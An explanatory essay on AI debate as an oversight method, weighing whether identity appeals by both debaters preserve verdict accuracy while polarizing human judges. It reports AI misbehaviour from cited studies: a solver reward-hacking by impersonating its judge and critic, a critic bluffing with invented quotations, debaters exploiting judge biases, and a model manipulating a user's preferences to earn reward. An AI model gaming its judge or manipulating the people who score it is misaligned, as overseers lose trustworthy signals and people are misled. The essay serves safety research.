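# When both AI debaters appeal to identity: accurate verdicts and polarized judges

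## AI debate, identity appeals and the two outcomes

AI debate is a method for supervising artificial intelligence in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question and a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, decides between them. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018 as a way for people to oversee systems that know more than they do. Research on it has mostly measured one outcome, the accuracy of the verdict, which is how often the judge picks the correct answer.

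Human judges belong to parties, churches, professions and moral communities, and a debater can try to win by appealing to those loyalties. If only one debater does this, the judge may reach the wrong verdict. If both do, the appeals may offset each other and leave verdicts as accurate as they would be without them. But the judge may still come away more hostile to the other political side, less trusting, or more extreme on the issue. A debate therefore has two outcomes, the verdict and the effect on the judge, and a good result on one doesn't guarantee a good result on the other.

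### How a debate works

A debate starts with two candidate answers to a question that the judge cannot easily settle. Usually the organisers assign one answer to each debater, so one of them has to defend a false answer. The debaters then argue for a fixed number of turns. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) gave each debater three turns of at most 100 words, and in each round both wrote without seeing what the other was writing. After the last turn, the judge reads the exchange and picks one answer as the verdict.

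Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, illustrate debate with a choice of holiday. One debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali, to a judge who knows little about either. The Alaska debater objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. The Bali debater replies that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. The Alaska debater has no answer, and Bali wins. The judge only had to follow a short dispute about one point, without knowing about passports beforehand or thinking to ask about them. A skilled opponent would have picked the strongest objection available, so she would probably have heard any better case against Bali.

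The main reason for trying debate on systems that know more than their supervisors is that a judge can often follow and check an argument she could never have come up with, and each debater has an incentive to point out the other's errors. Irving and Askell hypothesize that when both sides play as well as possible, the arguments that best convince a human judge lead to true and useful answers.

The hypothesis depends heavily on the judge. Irving and Askell describe debate as an amplifier, which they offer as an intuition rather than a finding. If a judge is biased but willing to adjust when someone exposes the bias, the debates could end up unbiased, but if she welcomes statements that reinforce an ethical bias (their example is in-group bias), the debates could end up more biased than she is.

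Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which one AI adviser argues for an assigned answer, typically the right one half of the time, and the judge asks questions. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, ran both formats over three rounds with people who held either mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19. Any difference between the formats measures what the opponent adds. In consultancy, nothing can offset an identity appeal because there is no opponent to make a counter-appeal.

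A supervisor can use a verdict as a check, relying on it to accept or reject a particular answer. Developers can also use verdicts as a training reward, converting them into numbers and adjusting a model so that it earns higher ones. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studies debate for this second use, as a source of reward labels when the judge is weaker than the model that gave the answer.

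*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) shows how the conversion works. The team, mostly at Google DeepMind, trained a model on mathematics problems by having it play both a solver, which writes a solution, and a critic, which argues that the solution is wrong. A weaker AI model judged each exchange eight times. The solver's reward was the share of votes for its solution, and the critic's was the remaining share. If six of the eight votes went to the solution, the solver received 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

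Under such a scheme, any habit that sways the judge earns reward, whether or not it carries information. In early runs without word limits, Kenton and colleagues found that critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words restored the balance. They think debate training will probably lead players to exploit the judge, which researchers call judge hacking, unless designers restrict them. Group loyalty is an obvious candidate for a similar weakness in human judges.

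### What an identity appeal looks like

An identity appeal is an argument that asks for agreement because of the group, party or moral community to which the judge belongs, rather than because of evidence. An invented case makes the difference visible. A school district has begun to require measles vaccination for enrolment, and the question is whether the requirement raised the vaccination rate. One debater argues that it did, and could write the argument in three ways:

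- Plainly: "In the year after the rule began, 95% of new pupils had the vaccine, up from 88%. In the next district, which has no such rule, the figure stayed at 88%."
- For a conservative judge, the same two sentences, followed by: "Conservatives here protect their neighbours' children while the liberals on the board make speeches. You know where our people stand."
- For a liberal judge, the same two sentences, followed by: "Those of us who respect science knew this already. Leave the denial to the conservatives."

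All three contain the same evidence. The extra sentences make it more comfortable, or more loyal, to believe that the rule worked, but no more likely that it did. A rough test of whether a sentence adds evidence is to delete it and ask whether the case for the answer gets weaker. A sentence can mention a group and still pass. For example, a survey in which conservative parents said that the rule prompted them to vaccinate would be evidence about the question, and a debater who cited it would be arguing normally.

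The opposing debater can point out that a free clinic opened that same summer and that the rate was already climbing. He can also tell the conservative judge, "No conservative believes a mandate does what families do for themselves, whatever the liberals on the board tell you." She has then heard two incompatible accounts of what people like her think, and they may well cancel out as reasons to choose one answer.

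The two debaters agree, though, in what they told the judge about liberals. The net effect of their appeals on her verdict is roughly the difference between them, which is close to zero when they are equally strong. The effect on her feelings about liberals could be closer to their sum. This is a conjecture about how people react, and it could be wrong, since hearing flattery from both sides might put her off both debaters. But it would explain how equally strong appeals could have little effect on her verdict and still polarize her.

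*The Moral Debater* (Alshomary, El Baff and colleagues, 2022) extended IBM's Project Debater, an automated debating system, to assemble arguments around chosen moral values such as care or loyalty. Only three liberals and three conservatives rated the results, so the study is more useful as an early example of machine-written moral arguments than as evidence about persuasion.

### Would AI debaters use identity appeals?

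The closest evidence concerns which side a model chooses to argue when it is given a description of the judge. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) started with 300 moral and opinion questions that have no agreed answer. They asked four models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, for their stance on each question several times and in different wordings, and kept the 145 questions on which every model was consistent. They then wrote a description of a judge whose outlook clashed with the model's stance. For instance, a model that put duty above retribution faced a vindictive judge inclined towards vigilante justice. They told the model that its goal was to convince this judge and asked which side it wanted to defend. They also asked the same question without describing the judge.

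When the models faced the opposed judge, they abandoned their earlier stance far more often. McNemar's test, which compares paired yes-or-no results, gave p-values below 0.0001 in both debate and consultancy. The effect of having an opponent varied by model. The two OpenAI models switched more often in debate, while Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched more often in consultancy.

This is good evidence that models use information about a judge when they have it, but weaker evidence about identity appeals. Switching sides is different from invoking the judge's group, and it is impossible in an ordinary debate, where the organisers assign the sides. A debater with an assigned side could still adapt its wording to the judge, but Carro and colleagues did not test for that. They also did not test whether adapting to the judge helps a debater win, since the AI model that gave the verdicts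 was told to stay objective and did not play the judge described to the debaters. The models also date from 2025 or earlier.

Some evidence points the other way. Rahman and colleagues had two AI models classify the persuasion strategies in their transcripts. The most common strategy was conflicting evidence, which appeared for about two thirds of the claims that human judges saw debated. Attempts to build rapport, encourage empathy or tell stories were rare. But the debaters knew nothing about their judges, so they had no particular identity to appeal to.

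Much of AI's persuasive strength also seems to come from information. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that AI systems shifted people's political attitudes more than elite human debaters did, but that the AI's advantage over coached debaters disappeared once it had to write at human length and speed. They traced the gap to how much information AI can deliver quickly. The researchers had prompted the AI to persuade by providing information, so the result doesn't show how a system would try to win if it chose its own strategy.

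An AI debater that has no information about its judge probably doesn't appeal to identity by default. Such appeals look more likely when the debater has a description of the judge and training rewards it for winning. In 2019, Irving and Askell warned that a system trained on human judgments might learn to put policy arguments in coded racial language because it sounds more convincing.

### The judge's state has three parts

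"Judge state" here covers the judge's post-debate feelings towards groups, trust in the debaters and the process, and attitudes on the issue. These feelings include affective polarization, the gap between a person's warmth towards her own political group and towards the opposing one.

Each part can move by itself. Suppose the conservative judge in the vaccination case correctly decides that the requirement raised the rate:

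- Her feelings change if she now thinks worse of her liberal neighbours, while she still considers the debate fair and holds the same view on school requirements.
- Her trust changes if she noticed that both debaters were flattering her and now doubts anything an AI debater writes, with no change in how she regards liberals or vaccination rules.
- Her attitudes change if she goes from mild to absolute opposition to school requirements, with the same warmth towards liberals and the same trust in the process.

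The last of these, her attitude, is easy to confuse with her verdict. The verdict is her answer to the specific question being debated (did the rate go up because of the rule?), while her attitude is her view on the wider issue (should schools have such rules at all?). She can reach the correct verdict and still become more extreme in her attitude.

Research on political chatbots suggests that outcomes can change separately, and that one can improve while another worsens. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) concerns conversations with chatbots that had a political identity, including ones that shared the participant's side but disagreed with the participant. These unexpected pairings may reduce polarization, but they left people with less trust in AI than a chatbot from their own side that agreed with them. The trust result was exploratory and outside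 the study's registered plan. *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026), on political argument with an AI partner, also treats the gap between people's opinions of the two parties and movement on the issue as separate outcomes. Neither study involved two AI debaters competing for a verdict, so they support keeping the measures separate but little more.

A debate can change a judge's attitudes without harming her. A judge who changes her mind because of good evidence has learned something, and one who loses trust in a manipulative debater may be right to. Identity appeals harm a judge if they leave her more hostile, more distrustful of people or procedures that had earned her trust, or more extreme than she would have been after the same debate without them.

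### Four possible results

With that comparison fixed, a debate in which both sides use identity appeals can end in four ways.

| | Judge kept | Judge harmed |
|---|---|---|
| **Verdict kept** | Judges are as accurate as in a plain debate and leave in the same state. | Judges are as accurate as in a plain debate but leave more hostile, less trusting or more extreme. |
| **Verdict harmed** | Judges make more mistakes, though their feelings, trust and attitudes are no worse. | Judges make more mistakes and also leave in a worse state. |

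In the "verdict kept, judge harmed" case, the debaters' identity appeals polarize the judge but leave the verdict accurate. Someone who records only verdicts can't distinguish this from the harmless case, where the verdict is also kept but the judge is unharmed. It also doesn't count as judge hacking, at least when that means exploiting a judge's errors to win, because neither debater gains an advantage.

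"Offsetting" is therefore clear only if the outcome is specified. Two appeals can offset each other's effects on the verdict but not on hostility or trust. Even for the verdict, overall accuracy can stay the same while individual judges change their answers. If 70 of 100 judges are right in a plain debate and 70 are right after the appeals, ten may have gone from right to wrong while ten others went from wrong to right.

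As of October 2026, no published experiment appears to have directly tested debates in which both AI debaters appeal to identity. The closest is *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), which added manipulative rhetoric to one side of a debate at a time and found that verdicts moved towards that side. It did not include debates in which both sides used such rhetoric, and it did not measure the judges' feelings or trust. The 2026 experiments by Carro and colleagues, with 507 human judges, recorded what people believed before the debate but kept that information from the debaters, and measured accuracy and confidence afterwards. Rahman and colleagues gave debaters a description of the judge in one part of their study, but those judges were AI models playing a persona, so that part could not show whether the debates made people resent their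 neighbours.

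## The case for judging a debate by its verdicts

Someone who cares only about verdicts can call a debate a success even if it left the judge angry. On this view, AI debate is meant to produce a correct training signal on questions that people cannot settle unaided, and the verdict carries all of that signal. Anger therefore affects the trained system only if it changes the verdict.

### How a verdict becomes a training signal

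Judging a debate by its verdicts fits the original design closely. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sets debate up as a zero-sum game in which each agent tries to maximise its own chance of winning. The proposal rests on the claim that, in this game, lying is harder than refuting a lie. If so, training a model to debate itself should push it towards honest answers, because dishonest ones would lose.

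From there, the argument for looking only at verdicts runs as follows:

1. The model learns from its reward, and the reward depends only on who won. If a calm judge and a furious judge pick the same winner, the model changes in exactly the same way.
2. Most training debates need no human reader. Human time is expensive, so Irving and colleagues suggest training another model to predict human verdicts and letting it judge most of the debates.
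3. After training, the debates can stop. The model simply gives its answer, and the people who use it never see an argument.
4. What lasts is therefore the trained model, and its honesty depends on whether the right side won.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), a later theoretical paper, makes the saving in human time explicit. It counts the human judgments needed for training and describes a procedure in which that number stays bounded however complex the models' own computations become. Needing fewer human judgments also reduces the number of people a debate could upset.

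The first step holds when the judge only picks a winner, but Irving and colleagues also consider letting her award a score between −1 and 1. An irritated judge might then give the winner a lower score without changing her mind about who won, so her irritation would still affect the model.

Irving and colleagues also consider effects on the judge besides her verdict, and worry that a capable system could talk a person into doing something dangerous. Their defences include keeping statements short and relying on the opponent, who can win by pointing out the attempt. An opponent could also counter identity appeals by pointing out that the other debater is flattering the judge instead of giving evidence. But he will do this only if it wins more often than flattering her too, which depends on whether judges punish flattery once someone exposes it.

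### Debate training against a single AI

The best evidence that debate can improve the training signal comes from a study Kenton and colleagues published in August 2026. Earlier studies, such as *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), trained debaters and tested whether judges became more accurate. Kenton and colleagues focused more on whether the model under training would get better at the task or learn to fool its judge.

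They trained the same model, from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash class, on competition-style mathematics problems in three ways:

- With debate, the solver faced a critic and a weaker AI judge.
- With a single AI, the same judge saw only the solution, with no critic.
- With true answers, a program checked each final answer against the reference. This gave a rough ceiling for the other two.

The judge stayed fixed throughout. In the debate and single-AI versions, the researchers used the true answers only for measurement, as if training on questions whose answers nobody knew.

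During training with a single AI, the judge's votes became steadily more favourable, while the share of correct solutions rose, peaked and then fell. This is reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task better. The solver had learned to insert text that impersonated the judge or the absent critic. It did so about 90% of the time once training was 30% complete, and almost always once training was 60% complete. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

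With a critic present, the solver did not develop these habits, and the judge's verdicts kept matching the correct answers for much longer. The critic learned to point out steps the solver had skipped, which often convinced the judge. It also learned to quibble about ambiguous wording, but this rarely worked. The researchers had instructed the critic to be an "Honest Broker" and to confirm correct solutions. Early in training it often conceded, but by the end it rarely did, because its reward came from winning.

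Peak accuracy on problems held back from training was 74.7% with debate, 72.6% with a single AI and 77.3% with true answers, which set the ceiling. Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the single AI and the ceiling (2.1 of 4.7 percentage points). The gain is modest, and the percentage is rough because the ceiling comes from one training run. Kenton and colleagues care more that accuracy stayed near its peak. Without an answer key, nobody can tell when a model has passed its best point, so a method whose accuracy doesn't collapse afterwards is very useful.

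The results were more awkward when the researchers deliberately weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words. The critic began to bluff, inventing quotations and falsely claiming that the solver had misread the problem, and the judge was easy to sway. Letting the solver reply brought accuracy almost back to the level the normal judge reached with a single critique. But it also made the tone worse, because the solver used bold type, capitals and accusations against the critic. Someone who looks only at verdicts would choose the version with the reply. That choice is hard to fault with an AI judge, but a human judge would have had to read the accusations.

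The study involved no identity appeals. The judge was an AI model with no party to defend, and the questions were mathematical. Kenton and colleagues also describe a concurrent project with a similar design in which accuracy rose but the critic increasingly exploited the judge. The study therefore supports using verdicts as a training signal under some conditions, but provides little evidence about human judges whose loyalties could affect their verdicts.

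### Errors that do not average out

Even a designer who doesn't care about the judge's feelings has a reason to worry about appeals to identity. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) set out the argument a developer would have to make to show that a system trained through debate is safe. They expect random errors by judges to cancel out over training, but not systematic errors, such as those caused by claims that play on human biases or emotions.

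Suppose judges get 20% of debates wrong. If the errors are random, the correct answer to any question still wins about 80% of the time, so the reward favours it. But if the errors all fall on questions where the correct answer embarrasses the judge's party, the model is rewarded for the wrong answer whenever such a question comes up, and more training makes it worse.

A post by the UK AI Security Institute tries to state exactly how much systematic error debate can tolerate. It assumes that the human judge is wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, and that nobody knows which ones. One debater argues for a statement and the other tries to refute it. The second debater may replace the judge's answers on up to a fraction ε of questions with any answers he likes. If the first debater can still win, her argument does not depend on any small set of answers that might be wrong. When both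 debaters have unlimited computing power, she can win exactly when such an argument exists. The result may not hold for debaters with realistic limits.

The protection could make sound arguments lose along with bad ones. A commenter on the post points out that the questions relevant to any one debate may be a tiny share of all questions, so the refuting debater could overrule every answer that matters to that debate without exceeding his allowance.

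A judge's error rate also depends on which questions she is asked. She might be wrong about 1% of the questions people ordinarily ask her, but trained debaters choose what to put in front of her and could steer most debates into that 1%. She would then be wrong most of the time, even with the same low error rate on ordinary questions.

Identity bias is probably easy to find, since a debater may only need to know or guess which party the judge supports. Designers can also predict roughly where the errors lie, so the assumption about unknown errors doesn't cover them. UK AISI hopes other methods can handle errors in known places. Buhl and colleagues suggest some possibilities, such as letting debaters block types of claim that people tend to get wrong, or finding the right number and type of judges. A designer could adopt either purely to keep verdicts accurate.

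An unchanged average accuracy also doesn't show that opposing appeals are safe for training. Suppose they make conservative judges more accurate when the truth embarrasses liberals and less accurate, by the same amount, when it embarrasses conservatives. Training would then reward the model for shading its answers on questions where the truth embarrasses conservatives. To avoid this, the appeals have to offset each other within each kind of question.

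Endorsing a wrong answer is also a more damaging error than rejecting a correct one. As *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* points out, the first teaches a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while the second only withholds a reward. In its experiments, which used AI judges and problems in code and logic, debate beat consultancy for three of five pairs of models. For those three, debate cut how often judges endorsed wrong answers by 7.3 to 10 percentage points, while they rejected correct ones about as often. An identity appeal would cause the more damaging error if it made a judge too ready to accept a false answer that the judge finds agreeable.

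### Why not reward debaters for a calm judge?

If hostility and distrust are bad, a developer could penalize debaters for causing them, but true answers can also upset people. Suppose the conservative judge in the vaccination case dislikes hearing that the school requirement worked. A debater free to choose which answer to defend, as in the 2018 proposal, wins 60% of the time with the true answer, while an opponent defending the false one wins 40%. If the developer subtracts 0.25 from a debater's expected reward when its answer upsets the judge, the expected reward for the true answer falls from 0.60 to 0.35, while the false answer's stays at 0.40. A debater would then do better to defend the false answer, even though the judge finds the true one more convincing.

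Calmer judges may not be more accurate. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Goel and Vartanian in which strong negative emotions reduced belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion. They call the result somewhat counterintuitive, and it is only one finding. They leave open whether people judge better when debates are calm and factual or when they stir strong emotions.

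Penalizing debaters for judges' distress could penalize them for telling unwelcome truths. That is a good reason to keep distress out of the reward, but a weaker reason not to measure it. In an experiment, some judges read a plain version of the debate with the same unwelcome truth, so any extra hostility among judges who read the identity appeals comes from the appeals. A reward calculated after a single debate has no such comparison.

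Verdicts can also be checked against a shared standard. People of any party can use the same answer key for a mathematics problem and count how often the judge was right. There is no agreed standard for whether a debate has been good for the judge. Suppose it leaves her five degrees colder towards the other party, on a survey scale from 0 to 100, but also better at spotting manipulation. Whether she is better off overall depends on how much weight each change deserves, and someone has to choose the weights. If an AI company chose them, it would be deciding how its judges ought to feel about a political party.

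This is a difficulty, but people can often agree that something got worse without agreeing on an ideal. A developer can prefer that its debates not make liberals and conservatives more hostile to each other without knowing how warmly they should regard each other. Whether the developer owes it to the judge as a person to avoid increasing that hostility is a separate question, which the argument from training doesn't cover.

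### When there is no answer to check

A verdict can be clearly judged right or wrong only when someone knows the answer, and debate is meant for questions where nobody does. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* notes that if developers had another source of truth, they would train on it directly.

Some questions, such as whether a research plan will succeed, have an answer that nobody can check yet, so the accuracy of a verdict is unknown. Others, such as whether schools should require vaccination at all, may have no answer that every reasonable person would accept, in which case accuracy is undefined until someone supplies another standard.

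The strongest work on debate mostly avoids such value questions. Buhl and colleagues limit their safety argument to AI research and exclude value judgments. Kenton and colleagues say that debate may work differently on value questions, since a judge may find it much harder to tell a persuasive or flattering argument from a sound one. The evidence for relying on verdicts is therefore best on questions where party loyalty is least likely to sway the judge. Identity appeals probably influence judges most on the value questions that these studies leave out.

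One possible standard is agreement after reflection. A verdict counts as correct if it matches what the judge would say with her biases pointed out, all relevant knowledge available and unlimited time to think. Nobody can observe this end point, which philosophers call reflective equilibrium, but researchers can approximate it by giving a sample of questions to teams with more expertise and time. When a commenter asked UK AISI how anyone could check ε without true answers, one of the replies proposed the same method. Reflection doesn't guarantee a single answer, since *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* predicts that disagreements between people and cultures will persist even then. The standard also assumes that the debate hasn't changed how the judge would reflect. If identity appeals have hardened her attitudes, she may reach a different conclusion from the one she would have reached before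 the debate.

Consistency is easier to test. Researchers can change a detail that should make no difference and see whether the verdict changes. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* cites an experiment that sent employers otherwise identical résumés under names that sounded either white or African American. Most people would agree that the name shouldn't affect who gets a call back, even though no one knows which applicants deserve one. For identity appeals, the equivalent test would swap the party labels in a debate and leave the evidence unchanged. A judge who changes her verdict has shown a bias, but a consistent judge may still be wrong every time. Two well-matched appeals could also make her more hostile while her verdicts stay consistent.

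A third option is to trust a verdict more when liberal and conservative judges both reach it. This would catch errors that only one side makes, but not errors that both share. Majority voting can even make verdicts less accurate if each judge is usually wrong. If three judges decide independently, their majority is right about 65% of the time when each is right 60% of the time, but only about 35% of the time when each is right 40% of the time. Judges from the same party are also unlikely to err independently, since the same appeal may sway them all. On a value question, disagreement may be the honest result, and rewarding agreement could teach a model to favour answers that offend nobody when it would do better to report that people disagree.

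A judge's verdict on a value question, such as whether schools should require vaccination, also largely expresses her attitude. An appeal that makes her attitude more extreme may change the verdict directly, and a developer who had planned to ignore her attitudes would be training the model on them by using her verdicts.

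## The case for protecting the judge as well

Suppose an experiment showed conclusively that opposing identity appeals never change a verdict, either in the debate where they occur or in any later one. Reasons for protecting the judge that treat her state only as a means to good verdicts would then no longer apply, but there would still be a case for protecting her on the view that it matters in its own right if a debate leaves a person more hostile or if someone manipulates her.

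Legal theorists have long argued about a similar split. According to the law article *Procedural Justice*, utilitarian scholars hold that procedural fairness is only a matter of costs and benefits, which may include people's preference for taking part. This view has gained ground in courts and universities but hasn't settled the question.

There are four main arguments for protecting the judge. The arguments about changing values and accepting unwelcome rulings concern what oversight requires of her, and the other two, about harm and manipulation, concern what a developer owes her.

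### A standard that moves with the judge

On value questions, the judge's own values are usually the standard for a correct answer. If a debate changes those values, it also changes which answer counts as correct, so it can score well against a standard it helped to set.

Wei Dai, who writes about AI safety, has a similar worry about AI in general. He worries that even an "aligned" system, one that tries to do what people want, could speed up progress in a bad direction compared with a world without AI. For example, it could produce moral arguments that are very persuasive but wrong, while sincerely trying to help.

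*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) formalizes the problem. A reward function is a rule that scores a system's actions. Standard training methods assume that a person has one fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues instead give each person a family of reward functions, written R<sub>θ</sub>, where θ is her cognitive state: her preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how she evaluates things. The system's actions can change θ as well as the outside world.

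Their simplest example is Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. At each step, an AI system can show him some or do nothing. Showing them once turns him into a believer, and from then on he wants more. Bob scores the first exposure at −100, but as a believer he scores each later one at +100. If doing nothing scores zero, the system's total from showing him conspiracy theories is:

- −100 after one step
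- 0 after two steps
- +100 after three steps, with another 100 for every step after that

A system that maximises Bob's running score over three or more steps will therefore convert him, even though he would have objected at the start. It shifts his preferences and then earns reward for satisfying them.

Holding the system to Bob's initial preferences only helps if those preferences are good. If he starts as a believer, the system will keep him one, and if he loses interest, it will try to win him back. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in.

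A debate verdict is closest to another rule they consider, in which the person scores the whole process from his final state. They think ordinary training on human feedback works roughly like this, because people compare a model's answers after reading them. Under this rule, converting Bob is rewarded after a single step, since Bob gives his score only after he has become a believer. A judge also gives her verdict after she has read the appeals, so rewarding debaters one debate at a time doesn't remove the incentive to change her.

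A debater has an opponent, unlike the system in Bob's case, but an opponent doesn't protect the judge from a change that both debaters encourage. If both tell the conservative judge to stand with her own people, she may start to give loyalty more weight than parental freedom or children's health, even if her verdict stays the same.

The best reply is that values sometimes ought to change. If a judge learns what measles can do to an infant and then cares more about school rules, protecting her from that change would be a kind of lock-in. In the online discussion *How to prevent “aligned” AIs from unintentionally corrupting human values?*, one commenter argues that "one ethical system's corruption is another ethical system's improvement". The commenter also expects it will get harder to work out what values people would have had without AI.

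Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of choosing whose preferences count, and find that each either encourages unwanted influence or makes the system too cautious to be much use. One of the cautious options lets the system act only if every version of the person would find the result at least as good as if it had done nothing, which rules out every action in Bob's case.

It is also unclear whether the judge's reflection or instinct deserves more trust. Dai counts moral reflection among people's built-in safety mechanisms. A commenter argued that reflection is the unsafe part, and that gut instinct stops people from killing a whole class of people because of a grand theory. If the commenter is right, an appeal to identity isn't corrupting just because it works on instinct.

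We can judge identity appeals without a general test for good value change, which nobody has. Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparing how a person's reward function changes with the system and without it. For identity appeals, the baseline is the same debate without them. Any further change in the judge is hard to call learning, unless belonging to a group is itself a reason for the answer.

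The argument is weak on questions of fact, since whether the rule raised the vaccination rate doesn't depend on anyone's values. Carroll and colleagues also use deliberately simple examples with no human data. These examples show that a system can benefit from changing the person who scores it, but not how often this would happen in practice.

This argument treats the judge's values as a means to correct verdicts, so verdict data could refute it. But researchers would need to compare her verdicts with something the appeals could not have changed, such as the verdicts of similar judges who read the debate without the appeals, or a considered view she recorded beforehand. Even then, they could miss the effect, because her changed values might affect only her answer to a later question.

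### Accepting a ruling against one's own side

Suppose a debate concludes that a policy the judge's party supports has failed. If the party's supporters, including the judge, dismiss the verdict, it constrains nobody. So oversight may need people who will accept verdicts against their own side. If acceptance depends on whether the process seemed fair, and identity appeals make it seem unfair, then the appeals damage oversight even when every verdict is right.

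There is some evidence that fairness matters this much. *The Role of Perceived Injustice in Defendants' Evaluations of Their Courtroom Experience* examines how satisfied people who had been through court were with legal authorities. Their satisfaction depended mainly on how fair they thought their treatment and outcome were. Once the analysis included perceived fairness, whether they had won or lost explained nothing more about their attitudes to courts and judges.

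The psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker began the best-known experiments on fair procedure in the 1970s. They compared adversary procedure, in which each side's advocate presents its case, with inquisitorial procedure, in which the decision-maker or a court investigator controls the evidence. AI debate follows the adversary pattern.

In their 1977 review of Thibaut and Walker's book, Diamond and Zeisel describe an experiment involving an imaginary charge of business espionage. The researchers led some participants to believe they were guilty and others to believe they were innocent, and told the rest nothing. Each participant then went through one kind of trial and received a verdict. Both participants and observers preferred the adversary trial.

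*Procedure and Outcome Effects on Reactions to Adjudicated Resolution of Conflicts* tested a situation closer to an unwelcome ruling. The researchers led 111 male students to believe they were charged with something they knew they hadn't done, tried them under one of the two kinds of procedure, and told them they had been found innocent or guilty. Those given the adversary trial rated both the trial and its verdict as fairer, and the verdict as more satisfying, more accurate and less biased.

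The preference for adversary procedure held across countries and roles:

- In *Reactions to Procedural Models for Adjudicative Conflict Resolution*, 178 people in the United States, Britain, France and West Germany rated four procedures. They generally preferred the more adversary ones, and this was not limited to the two countries whose courts already work that way.
- LaTour, Houlden and colleagues (1976), in *Procedure*, report that in an earlier experiment people liked adversary procedure best whether the evidence favoured them, went against them or was still unknown to them.

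Adversary procedure also had advantages for the decision itself. In another of Thibaut and Walker's experiments, half the participants first read cases in which similar conduct was usually unlawful, which biased them towards a guilty verdict. Everyone then received 25 facts suggesting the conduct in the new case was lawful and 25 suggesting it was unlawful. The bias had less effect when two opposing advocates presented the facts than when one person presented them all. Diamond and Zeisel suggest that people discount what they hear from someone they expect to be partisan.

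In *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*, Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973) studied advocates by asking 104 law students to buy facts about a stabbing and choose which ones to pass on to a judge. Some students worked for a client, while others had to help the judge reach a fair and accurate decision. When only a quarter of the available facts favoured their side, the students with clients bought about 26 facts on average, and the others about 20. But the students with clients passed on almost nothing that hurt their side. A judge who hears a partisan advocate therefore needs the opponent to supply the unfavourable facts.

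These results favour debate as a format, but they don't show that people would accept identity appeals, which none of the experiments tested. The experiments also mostly studied disputants, whereas a judge in an AI debate, or a citizen whose party loses one, has no advocate of her own. Thibaut and Walker found that disputants valued adversary trials for having two lawyers, having a lawyer on their own side and being able to choose that lawyer. Observers valued only the presence of two lawyers, which AI debate offers the public in the form of two debaters.

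Researchers also disagree about why control over the evidence matters to people. *Lay Expectations of the Civil Justice System* lists several explanations, including that people hope to influence the outcome and that they want to express themselves. A citizen who only reads a debate between two AI systems can do neither.

Diamond and Zeisel also object that students may not represent the wider public, and that the inquisitorial trials were sometimes parodies in which the judge learned everything by questioning the parties. Real European courts have opposing lawyers too, so the experiments provide little evidence about which real system is better.

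*The Truth-Justice Tradeoff* (Sevier, 2014) poses a stronger challenge. In its two studies, people thought that adversarial systems produced less truth than justice, and less truth than inquisitorial systems. Their views of the adversarial system, but not the inquisitorial one, also depended heavily on who won. If AI debate has the same weakness, people may lose confidence in it when their side loses, whether or not the debaters appeal to identity.

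In three later experiments, Sevier (2020), in *A [Relational] Theory of Procedure*, found that people saw some disputes, such as a "whodunit" murder case, as mainly about truth and others as mainly about justice. They were more willing to accept a tribunal and its decision when the procedure suited the dispute, for example when an inquisitorial procedure settled a question of fact. If the same pattern holds for AI, people might prefer an AI investigator to decide whether the vaccination rule worked and a debate to decide whether to have the rule at all. Debate would then be most acceptable on value questions, where its accuracy is hardest to check.

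The best reply is that people can accept a verdict that isn't accurate, and that oversight needs accuracy more than acceptance. The innocent students thought the adversary trials were more accurate, but the researchers apparently assigned the verdicts themselves, so the trials were not. A process that makes wrong verdicts easier to accept is worse than one that makes people suspicious of them. If a developer uses verdicts only to train a model, the public may never see a ruling that it has to accept.

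The argument is therefore much stronger for public rulings than for private training. The judge's trust matters here as a means of getting people to act on verdicts, so accuracy figures alone can't refute the argument. Researchers would have to measure whether people accept decisions that go against them. Experiments on trust after hostile debates are more relevant to that question than these imaginary trials.

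### Judges and the people around them

Judging debates is a job, and a job can harm the person who does it. If a solvent in a furniture workshop gave the staff headaches, the owner couldn't answer their complaint by pointing to the quality of the chairs. Likewise, accurate verdicts don't answer the complaint of a judge whose work has made her despise her neighbours. If she doesn't mind the contempt, as may happen, the harm falls mostly on the liberal family next door, who used to share the school run with her.

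This counts against opposing identity appeals only if they make judges more hostile than a plain debate would and the developer can get equally good verdicts without them. Courtroom research offers weak evidence about the hostility. In the experiment by Lind and colleagues, students who believed they faced a partisan opponent rated that person as less likeable, less peaceful and more biased than did students whose opponent was supposed to help the court. But those students were advocates. In an AI debate, software does that job, which is a point in its favour because there are no human advocates to come to dislike each other. A judge who only reads the exchange might not pick up any hostility, unless the debaters direct it at a group she already distrusts.

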